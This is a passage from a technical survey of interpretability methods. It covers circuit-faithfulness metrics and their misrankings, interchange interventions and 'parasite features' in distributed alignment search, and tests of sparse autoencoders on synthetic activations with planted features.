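|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Replacing each edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP with resampling | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, activation variant | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Replacing each edge in turn measures exactly what EAP estimates. This method had the best behaviour score on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores at finding the known circuit. This is only weak evidence against faithfulness, because the two results come from different networks and the method was so slow that it ran on fewer examples. Random scores should also average 0.5, so a result of 0.44 suggests a noisy measurement.

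The two versions of EAP recovered the known circuit about equally well, but their CMDs differ by a factor of ten. Mueller and colleagues used resampling for the evaluation, so they expected circuits found with resampling to do better. Part of a good behaviour score comes from using the same ablation in the search and the test.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, concludes that researchers should measure a circuit's faithfulness, not its overlap with circuits found earlier. Circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both overlapped heavily with earlier circuits, but those from EAP were less faithful. The advice is sensible when the earlier circuits are uncertain, but weaker when the circuit is known.

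### Small circuits can be empty too

Limiting a circuit's size rules out keeping the whole network, but some degenerate circuits can still pass. A comment on the LessWrong post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes how a search can exploit ablation. Suppose one component raises the correct answer's logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Ablating both leaves the output unchanged, so a search can remove both from the circuit even though each affects the logit. A very large graph has so many such combinations that a search can produce almost any output with very few nodes left. The commenter suggests ablating components partially or at random, which makes exact cancellation harder to achieve.

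Random circuits provide a negative control. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used them along with three stricter tests on six published circuits:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the model's.
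- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The two compiled circuits passed all three tests. The circuit for the Mary and John sentences failed all three, as did the one for Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit without making it less faithful. Both circuits that failed were still more faithful than most random circuits with 90 percent of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

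### A better circuit with a lower score

Geng and colleagues tested whether the better of two circuits of the same size scores higher on faithfulness. They edited reference circuits by replacing k components with k others from outside the circuit. The edits ranged from a single component to 75 percent of the circuit, usually with 30 random versions for each edit size.

Four reference circuits came from published studies of pretrained models: the Mary and John sentences (963 edges), Greater-Than (235 edges), Python documentation (24 edges) and three-letter acronyms (8 heads). Ten more were the known circuits of InterpBench networks. The published circuits are hypotheses, and the Python one looks poor. It gave the same answer as its model on only 34 percent of test prompts, and three of the four discovery methods found circuits of the same size that did better on average.

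For every circuit, Geng and colleagues computed faithfulness F on 100 prompts and a second quantity, Q, on another 100. Q is the share of answers that match the intact model's answer, including its mistakes. They always measured Q with resampling, using three donors per prompt. For Greater-Than they instead counted any later year as right. A pair is misranked when B is the better circuit by Q and W has the higher faithfulness:

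Q(B) > Q(W) but F_a(W) > F_a(B)

The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among the edited circuits, with ties counted as not misranked.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On Greater-Than under zero ablation, faithfulness favoured the worse circuit more than half the time. The circuits it wrongly preferred were on average 25.5 percentage points worse on Q. In the InterpBench networks, its error rate under resampling ranged from 0.7 to 16.3 percent.

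Faithfulness also misranked circuits from real discovery methods. Geng and colleagues ran four methods 30 times on each task and cut every circuit to the size of the reference. On the four pretrained-model tasks under resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2 percent of pairs from Edge-SP (subnetwork probing on edges), 15.9 percent from EAP, 20.6 percent from ACDC and 24.4 percent from EAP-IG.

They attribute the misrankings to ablation changing the inputs of the components that remain. A circuit can then score well because it works well with the replaced signals rather than because it reproduces what the network normally does. They call this context distortion. To test the explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits. In 96 of the pairs, they found a set of signals that made faithfulness scores favour the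 better circuit, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of connections was enough.

### Is matching answers a fair yardstick?

Q is also a behavioural measure taken from an ablated network. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the mechanism that produces them. Q also considers only the top answer and can disagree with KL divergence when KL is arguably right.

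Suppose the intact model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Its divergence from the model is

0.51 ln(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.51) ≈ 0.001

Another circuit gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and its divergence is

0.51 ln(0.51/0.9) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.1) ≈ 0.49

The first circuit scores much better on KL because it is a nearly perfect copy. The second scores better on Q because the first has flipped the answer. If a test set contained many prompts like this one, the study would count a misranking even though most people would say the more faithful circuit was the better one.

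This matters most for the misranking rates of 13.2 to 24.4 percent. Among those misranked pairs, the median loss on Q was 0.67 points. For a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts and three donors give 300 answers, so 0.67 points is two answers. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of 5 points or more, or 0.7 percent of all the pairs compared. The misranking rates mostly show that two reasonable measures rank circuits differently when the circuits behave almost identically, and a new set of prompts might well reverse many of the orderings. For the edited circuits under resampling, 333 of about 50,500 pairs, again 0.7 percent, were misranked with a loss of at least 5 points.

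Close calls cannot plausibly explain the results for zero ablation. In 10,607 of the 16,234 misrankings on the pretrained-model tasks, or 21 percent of all pairs, the preferred circuit was worse by at least 5 points. But these comparisons set faithfulness under zero ablation against Q under resampling, so the ablation differs as well as the formula. A circuit that lacks an edge carrying a constant signal loses that signal under zero ablation and keeps it under resampling. Miller and colleagues had already shown that the choice of ablation changes a circuit's score. The new finding is that it often changes which of two equally large circuits scores higher, and by a wide margin. This does not establish which of the two is closer to the mechanism.

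The InterpBench networks help here because their circuits are known. In one of them, faithfulness under zero ablation misranked the known circuit against edited copies in 129 of 180 comparisons, and the preferred circuits were on average 61 points worse on Q. The objection to Q is weak here because the edits replaced parts of a circuit that the network was trained to use. The misrankings may be due to zero ablation, which also disrupted some of these networks in Gupta and colleagues' checks. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked the known circuit in only 50 of 1,769 comparisons, and in those 50 the preferred circuit was always less than 5 points worse on Q. That is a respectable record, but random edits are easier to rank correctly than circuits that a search has selected for their high scores.

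Some failures persist when the formula changes. Geng and colleagues repeated the comparisons with two other scores, which measure how far the correct answer leads the alternatives in logits or in probability. If the first answer is correct in the example above, both scores rank the second circuit higher, as Q does. Yet among discovered circuits for the pretrained-model tasks, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, counting each ablation separately. In 144 of these, the worse circuit was at least 5 points behind. Averaging could explain some of these failures, since a few very large leads can outweigh many small losses.

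The 96 reversals are hard to interpret because some may be accidental. Restoring every missing signal would turn both circuits back into the full network, so a large restoration brings their scores closer together and may reverse their ranking by chance, and the search had up to 50 attempts per pair. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, and they did not try the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If the search reversed correct rankings just as often, the experiment would show that rankings are fragile, not that distorted context causes the wrong ones. The fragility is well supported, because restoring a few signals often changed which circuit scored higher, and the change carried over to new prompts.

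### Comparing circuits between networks

Researchers also compare circuits to learn whether two networks work the same way. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested such comparisons on transformers that predict the next step of a short proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Four of the nine tasks use one rule of logic, and five combine rules. For example, a network might have to prove "p and q" from proofs of p and of q, or use that step inside a proof of "(p and q) or r". Names and irrelevant premises vary at random. The rules are known exactly, but they do not determine which network components apply them.

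Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary network with one trained with 75 percent of its weights held at zero. They extracted three kinds of graph from each: a compact circuit that preserves the predictions, a wider graph that includes the components feeding it, and a graph pruned until the loss reached a set budget. To measure overlap, they listed the ten highest-scoring attention heads from each network and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one.

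On problems that both networks solved, the overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had the same score, and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, so it tended to pick the same ones in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, using the same graphs and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or roughly half a shared head.

Sheng and Fu's results also depended on what they compared. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. Extracting the circuit twice from a single network gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse network. They also ranked three ways of preparing a network for reinforcement learning by the size of the resulting pruned graphs, and the ranking changed when they raised the loss budget from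 0.04 to 0.08. They recommend that every study state which graph it reports, the extraction rule and threshold, how it breaks ties, and what a random baseline would score.

The two networks may compute the same way despite the low overlap, because reordering the heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves a network's outputs unchanged. A head in one network may therefore do the job of a differently numbered head in the other. In a separate analysis of individual weights, which produced no ties, the top ten heads overlapped barely more than chance would predict. Removing the highest-ranked weights still did more damage than removing random ones in 16 of 18 cases, so the method found weights that mattered in each network.

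Claims about a single network avoid the matching problem. In the sparse network after reinforcement learning, Sheng and Fu ablated the components that appeared in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed above 99 percent. They could run this test because they knew the structure of the tasks, and therefore which abilities should fail and which should survive.

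## Matching a network to an algorithm by swapping activations

Researchers test a claim about which algorithm a network runs by writing the algorithm as a small program with named variables and checking whether the network responds to interventions as the program does. If it does, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that stays correct even when someone changes the intermediate steps.

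### Swapping one variable

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The network solves the task perfectly, but it could do so in several ways. One candidate program has a single intermediate variable, P:

P = X + Y
output = P + Z

If the base input is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source input is 7 + 1 + 5, then P, the sum of the first two numbers, is 5 on the base and 8 on the source. An interchange intervention on P, the kind of swap Gupta and colleagues used to train their networks, replaces the 5 with the 8, so the program outputs 8 + 4 = 12 on the base. A network that follows the program should also output 12 when the activations that represent P are swapped in the same way. A rival program that adds the last two numbers first outputs 2 + 6 = 8 after the corresponding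 swap. Both programs output 9 for the base and 13 for the source, so they can't be told apart without interventions.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which network and program agree after the swap:

IIA = average over pairs (b, s) of [1 if the two outputs after the swap are equal, otherwise 0]

A full causal abstraction requires agreement on every permitted intervention, and IIA estimates how close the network comes.

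The experimenter still has to find the part of the activations that stands for P, which usually spans many neurons. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it from data. DAS uses an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activation vector in new coordinates, and reserves k of those coordinates for the variable. Each intervention has four steps:

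1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the activation vectors h_b and h_s.
2. Apply φ to both.
3. Replace the k reserved coordinates of φ(h_b) with those of φ(h_s).
4. Apply the inverse of φ and let the network finish its computation.

Training adjusts φ until the outputs match the program's, while the network's own weights stay fixed. In the original method φ is a rotation. If the variable has a single coordinate, corresponding to a direction r of length 1, the four steps reduce to

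h′ = h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ r

The dot product ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ measures how far apart the two inputs are along r, and the intervention moves the base by that distance along r.

Using 256 coordinates, Pîslar and colleagues could locate X, Y and Z separately in layers 1 to 4. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. In the layers between, X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, but none of the three fitted fully, so the paper proposes combining several programs that apply to different inputs.

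One program, in which P is the total X + Y + Z and the output is P, had perfect IIA at every layer. Swapping P replaces the base's answer with the source's, and so does any swap that carries over enough information about the source. In the early layers the network apparently had not added anything yet, but the claim that those layers contain the total still passed, much as a circuit that keeps the whole network passes trivially.

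### A map that can fit anything

The ambiguity extends well beyond such trivial programs, which are easy to recognise. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively and found that several algorithms could match the same network and that one algorithm could match different parts of it. Sun and Toneva note that this undermines both usual approaches, because a researcher who starts from a circuit can match more than one algorithm to it, and one who starts from an algorithm can find more than one place for it. A perfect match therefore shows only that an algorithm is among those that fit.

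Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the set of algorithms that fit can include all of them. If φ may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
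- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network answers every ordinary input correctly.

These assumptions are mild. The paper proves that, ignoring rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for randomly initialised transformers. The third can fail in principle for models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

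The proof turns φ into a lookup table. Countably many inputs produce only countably many activation vectors, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each vector a unique number in every coordinate. The coordinate reserved for P then identifies the whole source input, and a spare coordinate identifies the whole base input. After a swap, the coordinates form a combination that no input produces without a swap, such as "P from 7 + 1 + 5, the rest from 2 + 3 + 4". The first program outputs 12 for this combination, so the inverse of φ sends it to an unused activation vector from which the network outputs 12. The third assumption ensures that there are enough such vectors for every combination to have its own. To make the rival program fit, the inverse would send the same combination to a vector from which the network outputs 8.

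In this construction the map does the algorithm's work, and the network contributes little beyond its ability to produce each possible answer.

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn, as Sutter and colleagues found in one example. They trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of vectors are of the same kind, either both made up of equal vectors or both made up of unequal ones. They then tested a program whose intermediate variable is a copy of the first vector. Even with a flexible neural network as φ, IIA stayed near 50 percent, the level expected from guessing. The map could memorise 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million. For a program that checks each pair for equality separately, the same kind of map reached over 80 percent IIA on networks with random weights.

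Their results on the Mary and John sentences are more worrying. The program has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses this to pick the right name. The tests used four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest ever learn the task. With a flexible map, IIA was 100 percent on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. These models cannot do the task, so the ability to pick the right name after a swap must have come from training the map, which used a million interventions.

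### Why straight directions are safer

Linear maps cannot build a lookup table of this kind because they apply the same stretching and turning to every activation vector. In the 410-million-parameter model, IIA with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and approached 100 percent only at the end of training. IIA with the most flexible map was close to 100 percent throughout, even at the start, before the model had learned anything.

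This looks like a good reason to allow only linear maps, but they may miss variables that a network uses, because some information may not lie along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged on a circle and numbers on a helix. They also admit that they cannot turn the intuition in favour of linear maps into an argument. Their linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the model's accuracy on the task, so even these maps may have supplied part of the solution.

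A map between a network and an algorithm can miss the algorithm the network really uses if it is too strict, or match one the network doesn't use if it is too permissive. Nobody has a principled way to choose how strict the map should be. Researchers faced the same problem years earlier with probes, where a sufficiently powerful classifier could learn the property it was supposed to detect, and they never settled it.

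### The inert gender neuron

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that linear maps, too, can make a network appear to use a variable that it doesn't. The paper's thought experiment starts from a language model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are"). Someone adds one neuron to a middle layer. Its value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input.

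We can now test an absurd program that outputs "is" if the subject is masculine and "are" if it is feminine. The model does not do this, since it writes "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter".

Some made-up numbers show how the program can pass anyway. Describe each activation vector by a pair (g, n), where g is the gender neuron and n is the position along a direction that controls the verb. The model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so let "man" be (−1, −0.5) and "woman" be (1, −0.5). DAS can choose the direction halfway between the two axes, r = (1, 1)/√2. With "man" as base and "woman" as source, the difference is (2, 0), and the formula for h′ adds (1, 1) to the base:

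(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

Now n is positive and the model outputs "are", as the absurd program requires. The swap in the other direction adds (−1, −1) to "woman", and the verb stays "is". Swaps between two men or two women change nothing, and IIA is 100 percent.

The example needs a discriminative direction, here the gender neuron, which separates the two classes of input, and a steering direction, which changes the output when someone pushes the activations along it. The network never uses the discriminative direction to set the steering direction, but an intervention along a line between them copies a difference from the first to the second. The authors call the result a parasite feature.

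More general linear maps make this easier. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, whereas an invertible linear map can use different ones:

h′ = h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w, with ⟨r, w⟩ = 1

If singular subjects were at n = −2, the rotation would move "man" only to −1, and the verb would still be "is". A linear map can read along r = (1, 0) and write along w = (1, 1.25), which adds 2.5 to n and takes it to 0.5. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever there is room for an amplification factor c:

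(longest move needed to change an output) / (smallest gap between the classes) < c < (shortest distance to the steering threshold) / (widest spread within a class)

The factor must be large enough that swaps between classes change the output, and small enough that swaps within a class do not. The condition does not require the network to connect the two directions. A similar theorem holds for rotations, under stricter conditions.

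### The dispute over subspace illusions

The inert neuron resembles an example that started an argument in 2023. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, by Makelov and colleagues, described interventions that combine a disconnected direction, which varies between inputs but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but stays constant on ordinary inputs. Intervening along a line between them changes the behaviour by activating a pathway that the network was not using. The paper called this an interpretability illusion because the experimenter only seems to have found the variable that normally controls the behaviour.

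Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention is not wrong just because it uses a disconnected direction. They argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating interventions, and that whether an intervention is wrong depends on what "cause" means. Geiger, whose group developed DAS, co-authored both papers.

Wu and colleagues have a good point about real features. Suppose that two classes of input lie at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and that later layers read only the second coordinate. The variable runs along the diagonal, so its first coordinate is disconnected from the output. Swapping along the diagonal is still a fair description of what the network does, because the second coordinate changes with the class. Makelov and colleagues have a good point about a different case, in which the classes lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the second coordinate varies only when the experimenter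 moves it. Both cases involve a disconnected part, but they differ in whether the coordinate that drives the output already varies with the proposed variable when nobody is intervening.

Sutter and colleagues treat the illusions as a special case of parasite features. In their account, the discriminative direction may have a real use elsewhere in the network, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. The error is combining two directions that are causally independent in the network. This criterion is broader but less exact, since they define "causally independent" informally and offer only conditions that usually suffice for it.

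### Parasites in real models

The search for parasites in trained models used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. This map rotates the activation vector, applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of those two.

The first task was the absurd rule about gender and verbs, with 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 for testing. In Pythia-1b, the slightly more flexible map controlled the verb more strongly than a rotation did. The paper reports the natural logarithm of the factor by which an intervention multiplies the odds of the intended verb form. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer reached 2.83 with the more flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation, or factors of about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation scored slightly higher, 2.53 against 2.46, so even the standard version of DAS can apparently give a nonsensical rule considerable support. For comparison,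 real number agreement in Pythia-1b reached 4.3, or a factor of about 74.

Nobody would believe the gender rule, so finding it does little harm, but a researcher could easily believe the result of the second task. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and the MIB benchmark includes the hypothesis that it uses a carry variable, as people do on paper. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model uses this variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well, especially at layer 20.

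Sutter and colleagues made three checks on it. They first tested whether the same procedure would also find impossible carries. Using the same inputs and layer, they trained maps to change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, whenever the carry changed. Every map reached at least 96.6 percent accuracy. One of them turns 91 into 88, which no sensible addition algorithm would do when it loses a carry. The success of the map that changes the answer by 10 is therefore weak evidence for a carry variable.

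Next, they removed the two coordinates entirely. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent (standard deviation 0.13) after removing two random coordinates. The drop is a little larger than chance would suggest, so the coordinates may have some minor role. But 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits produce a carry, so a model that relied on these coordinates for the carry should have made far more mistakes. The authors call this strong evidence rather than proof because other components might have compensated for the loss, as the heads in GPT-2 small did.

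The most informative check mapped the whole two-dimensional space by moving randomly chosen inputs to each point and recording how the output changed. For subject-verb number agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. For the carry, sums with a carry and sums without one formed separate clusters, but both lay in a region where the answer did not change. The answer changed only at points away from both clusters, in a direction perpendicular to the line between them.

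The perpendicular directions are suggestive, but a linear map can change angles. The position of the clusters is better evidence. It implies that the answer stays the same if someone swaps both coordinates instead of one, which moves a sum with a carry to where sums without a carry naturally lie. Likewise, in the gender neuron example, replacing both g and n of "man" with those of "woman" leaves the verb at "is". A real variable should still have its effect when the swap is more complete.

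None of this shows that Llama has no carry variable. It could encode one along a curve that these maps cannot follow.

### Known algorithms, new inputs and random networks

The 100 percent result on untrained Pythia models came from a test with new sentences but names the map had seen in training. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing on the 410-million-parameter model, even a flexible map could no longer match the program to the random network, presumably because the earlier map had memorised what to do with particular names. On the trained network, the flexible map still reached 100 percent and a linear one did reasonably well.

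Parasites can still work on new words, however. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, Llama read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive. The false program made the judgement depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. None of the nouns or adjectives in the test appeared in the training set, yet the intervention still multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37. We would expect this if a parasite joins two directions that each work for many words. The map then captures something general about the model other than the algorithm.

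Random networks are also a poor control for parasites, because an untrained network may lack the steering directions that a parasite needs. A better negative control keeps the trained network and tests an algorithm known to be false, as in the tests with the gender rule and the impossible carries. If the false algorithm scores about as well as the proposed one, the proposed one has little support.

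Networks with a known algorithm allow a direct comparison between a true and a false account of the same behaviour. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three conditions, A, B and C, each of which says that two vectors are equal. The correct answer is

(A and B) or (B and C), which is the same as B and (A or C)

The two sides describe different programs. The first has "A and B" and "B and C" as its intermediate variables, and the second has "B" and "A or C". They always give the same answer, but interventions affect them differently. When all three conditions are true, setting "A and B" to false leaves the first program's answer true, because "B and C" is still true, but setting "B" to false makes the second program's answer false.

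Using interchange intervention training, the researchers made one network follow the first program and another follow the second, and then tested both programs on each. At the layer where they had placed the variables, linear maps gave these results:

| Network trained to follow | IIA of the first program | IIA of the second program |
|---|---|---|
| First program | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| Second program | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |

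Flexible maps scored close to 1 in all four cells and so could not identify the right program.

This is the best evidence for linear maps, but it comes from favourable conditions. The training assigned each variable to a fixed set of neurons, so a linear map was bound to find the true program, and the informative scores are the 0.75 and 0.65 for the false programs. A moderately high score can also mislead, since a researcher who had thought of only one of the false programs might have taken 0.75 as partial confirmation.

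Sun and Toneva have already built a larger collection of this kind. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They compiled each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of each transformer, all with at least 96 percent accuracy. Their method compares networks by how similar their activations are and doesn't need a proposed algorithm. On its scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01. Researchers could test DAS on the same 600 networks, using one true program and five false ones for each network.

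## Synthetic activations with planted features

Researchers can test methods for finding features without using a network. They choose a set of directions, decide how often each one is active, and add up the active ones to produce artificial activation vectors. They then give the method only the vectors and test whether it recovers the directions. The researchers know every direction and which ones are active in each vector, information that nobody has for a language model.

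### More features than dimensions

These tests assume superposition, so each activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions that outnumber the dimensions:

x = Σ a_j f_j

Here f_j is the direction of feature j and a_j is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. The directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, but in a space with many dimensions they can come close. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) fits 16,384 directions into 768 dimensions, and the cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, compared with 0 for a right angle. If only a few features are active at once, these small overlaps add little noise.

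A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this sum. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list z of mostly zero values, one for each latent, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction d_j of one latent, and together the columns form the SAE's dictionary. In the standard version, training minimizes

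average of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j| )

The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes active latents. Neither term depends on the true directions, so a low loss does not guarantee that the dictionary contains them.

Newer designs control the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest values for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the input from its first few latents alone as well as from the full set.

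### Measuring recovery

On real activations, researchers often report explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average vector. With planted features they can also check the dictionary itself. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compare each true feature with its nearest latent:

Recovery(f_i) = max over j of cos(f_i, d_j)

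This measure allows one latent to count for several similar features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAE metrics, describes two others. GT-MCC pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine (ignoring signs), and reports the average. GT-F1 checks whether each latent is active at the same times as its best-matching feature. It combines precision, the share of the latent's activity that is correct, with recall, the share of the feature's activity that the latent catches:

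F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent can point in the right direction and still be active at the wrong times. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths more variable, GT-MCC rose and GT-F1 fell for every type of SAE. The cosine measures also have a baseline above zero. With 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, a feature's nearest latent has a cosine of about 0.35.

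### A wrong dictionary that looks better

Suppose that A and B are orthogonal directions of length 1 and that B is active only when A is. The activation vector is then either A or A + B. A dictionary that contains A and A + B can rebuild both:

| Active features | Using the true dictionary | Using the wrong dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| A and B | A, B | A + B |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly, but the wrong one uses at most one latent for each. If every latent has length 1, the penalty for the vector A + B is 1 + 1 = 2 with the true dictionary and √2 ≈ 1.41 with the wrong one. Training therefore favours the wrong dictionary, although its second latent has a cosine similarity of only 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with B.

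In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that this happens in practice. They planted four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, with A active on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When B occurred only with A, the SAE learned one latent for A and another for A + B, and the latent for A did not respond when B was present. It therefore missed a fifth of A's occurrences, for an F1 of 0.89. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and they also found it in SAEs for language models, where a latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S did not respond to "short".

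The activations alone cannot show that the second dictionary is wrong, because two features A and A + B that never occur together would produce exactly the same vectors. Only the researchers' records show which features they planted. A real network might settle the question if its later layers used A separately, but synthetic activations have no later layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly notes that, without further assumptions, no method trained only to reconstruct activations can reliably separate features that always occur together.

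The perfect tie also depends on the strengths of A and B. If these vary independently, the sums of the two features no longer lie along a single line, so one latent cannot reconstruct them all. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) therefore assumes in its model of absorption that the two strengths are proportional whenever both features are present.

Matryoshka SAEs help here by assuming that general features should come first. A small group of latents has to rebuild the input alone, and it does this better if its latent for A stays active when B is present. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs on a toy hierarchy of features. An ordinary SAE mixed general features with specific ones, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered them with little overlap.

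### Good reconstruction with few true features

Reconstruction can mislead even when features have no hierarchy. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the planted data. In one version, all the features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, because real networks also seem to have a long tail of rare features.

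When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When the feature frequencies had a long tail, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs then recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them very common ones.

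That result is less bad than it sounds, because some features occur much more often than others. At the frequencies used in this test, an SAE that finds only the most common 8 percent of features still captures about 55 percent of all feature occurrences. It would be of little use, though, to someone looking for a rare feature, such as one connected with an unusual kind of misbehaviour.

TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9 percent of the features when they were equally frequent and 43 percent when their frequencies had a long tail. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fixing the number of active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's result with equal frequencies also shows that those activations contained enough information to find the features, so the other three failures were not inevitable.

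It is unclear whether TopK keeps its advantage on real activations. TopK SAEs trained on a language model scored only slightly better on standard metrics than versions with parts frozen at random values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the advantage was an artifact of the simple setup, but those metrics do not measure how many of the model's features TopK recovered.

A language model may be harder than Korznikov and colleagues' test because its features are correlated, but it may also be easier because it has more dimensions, so its features can overlap less. Korznikov and colleagues also argue that more realistic data would only be harder, since their features were independent, but they don't account for this overlap. In their data, the cosine between a planted direction and its closest neighbour is typically about 0.36, more than twice the figure in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso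 estimate that even the overlap in SynthSAEBench, their own benchmark, corresponds to about a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion parameters.

### A larger and more realistic test

SynthSAEBench adds correlations and hierarchy to the planted features. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which each parent has four children, as "animal" might have "dog" and "bird" among its children. The benchmark generates each activation in four steps:

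1. It draws a random number for every feature, with slight correlations between them, and activates the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds determine how common each feature is.
2. It turns off any feature whose parent is inactive. If several children of one parent are active, it keeps one of them at random.
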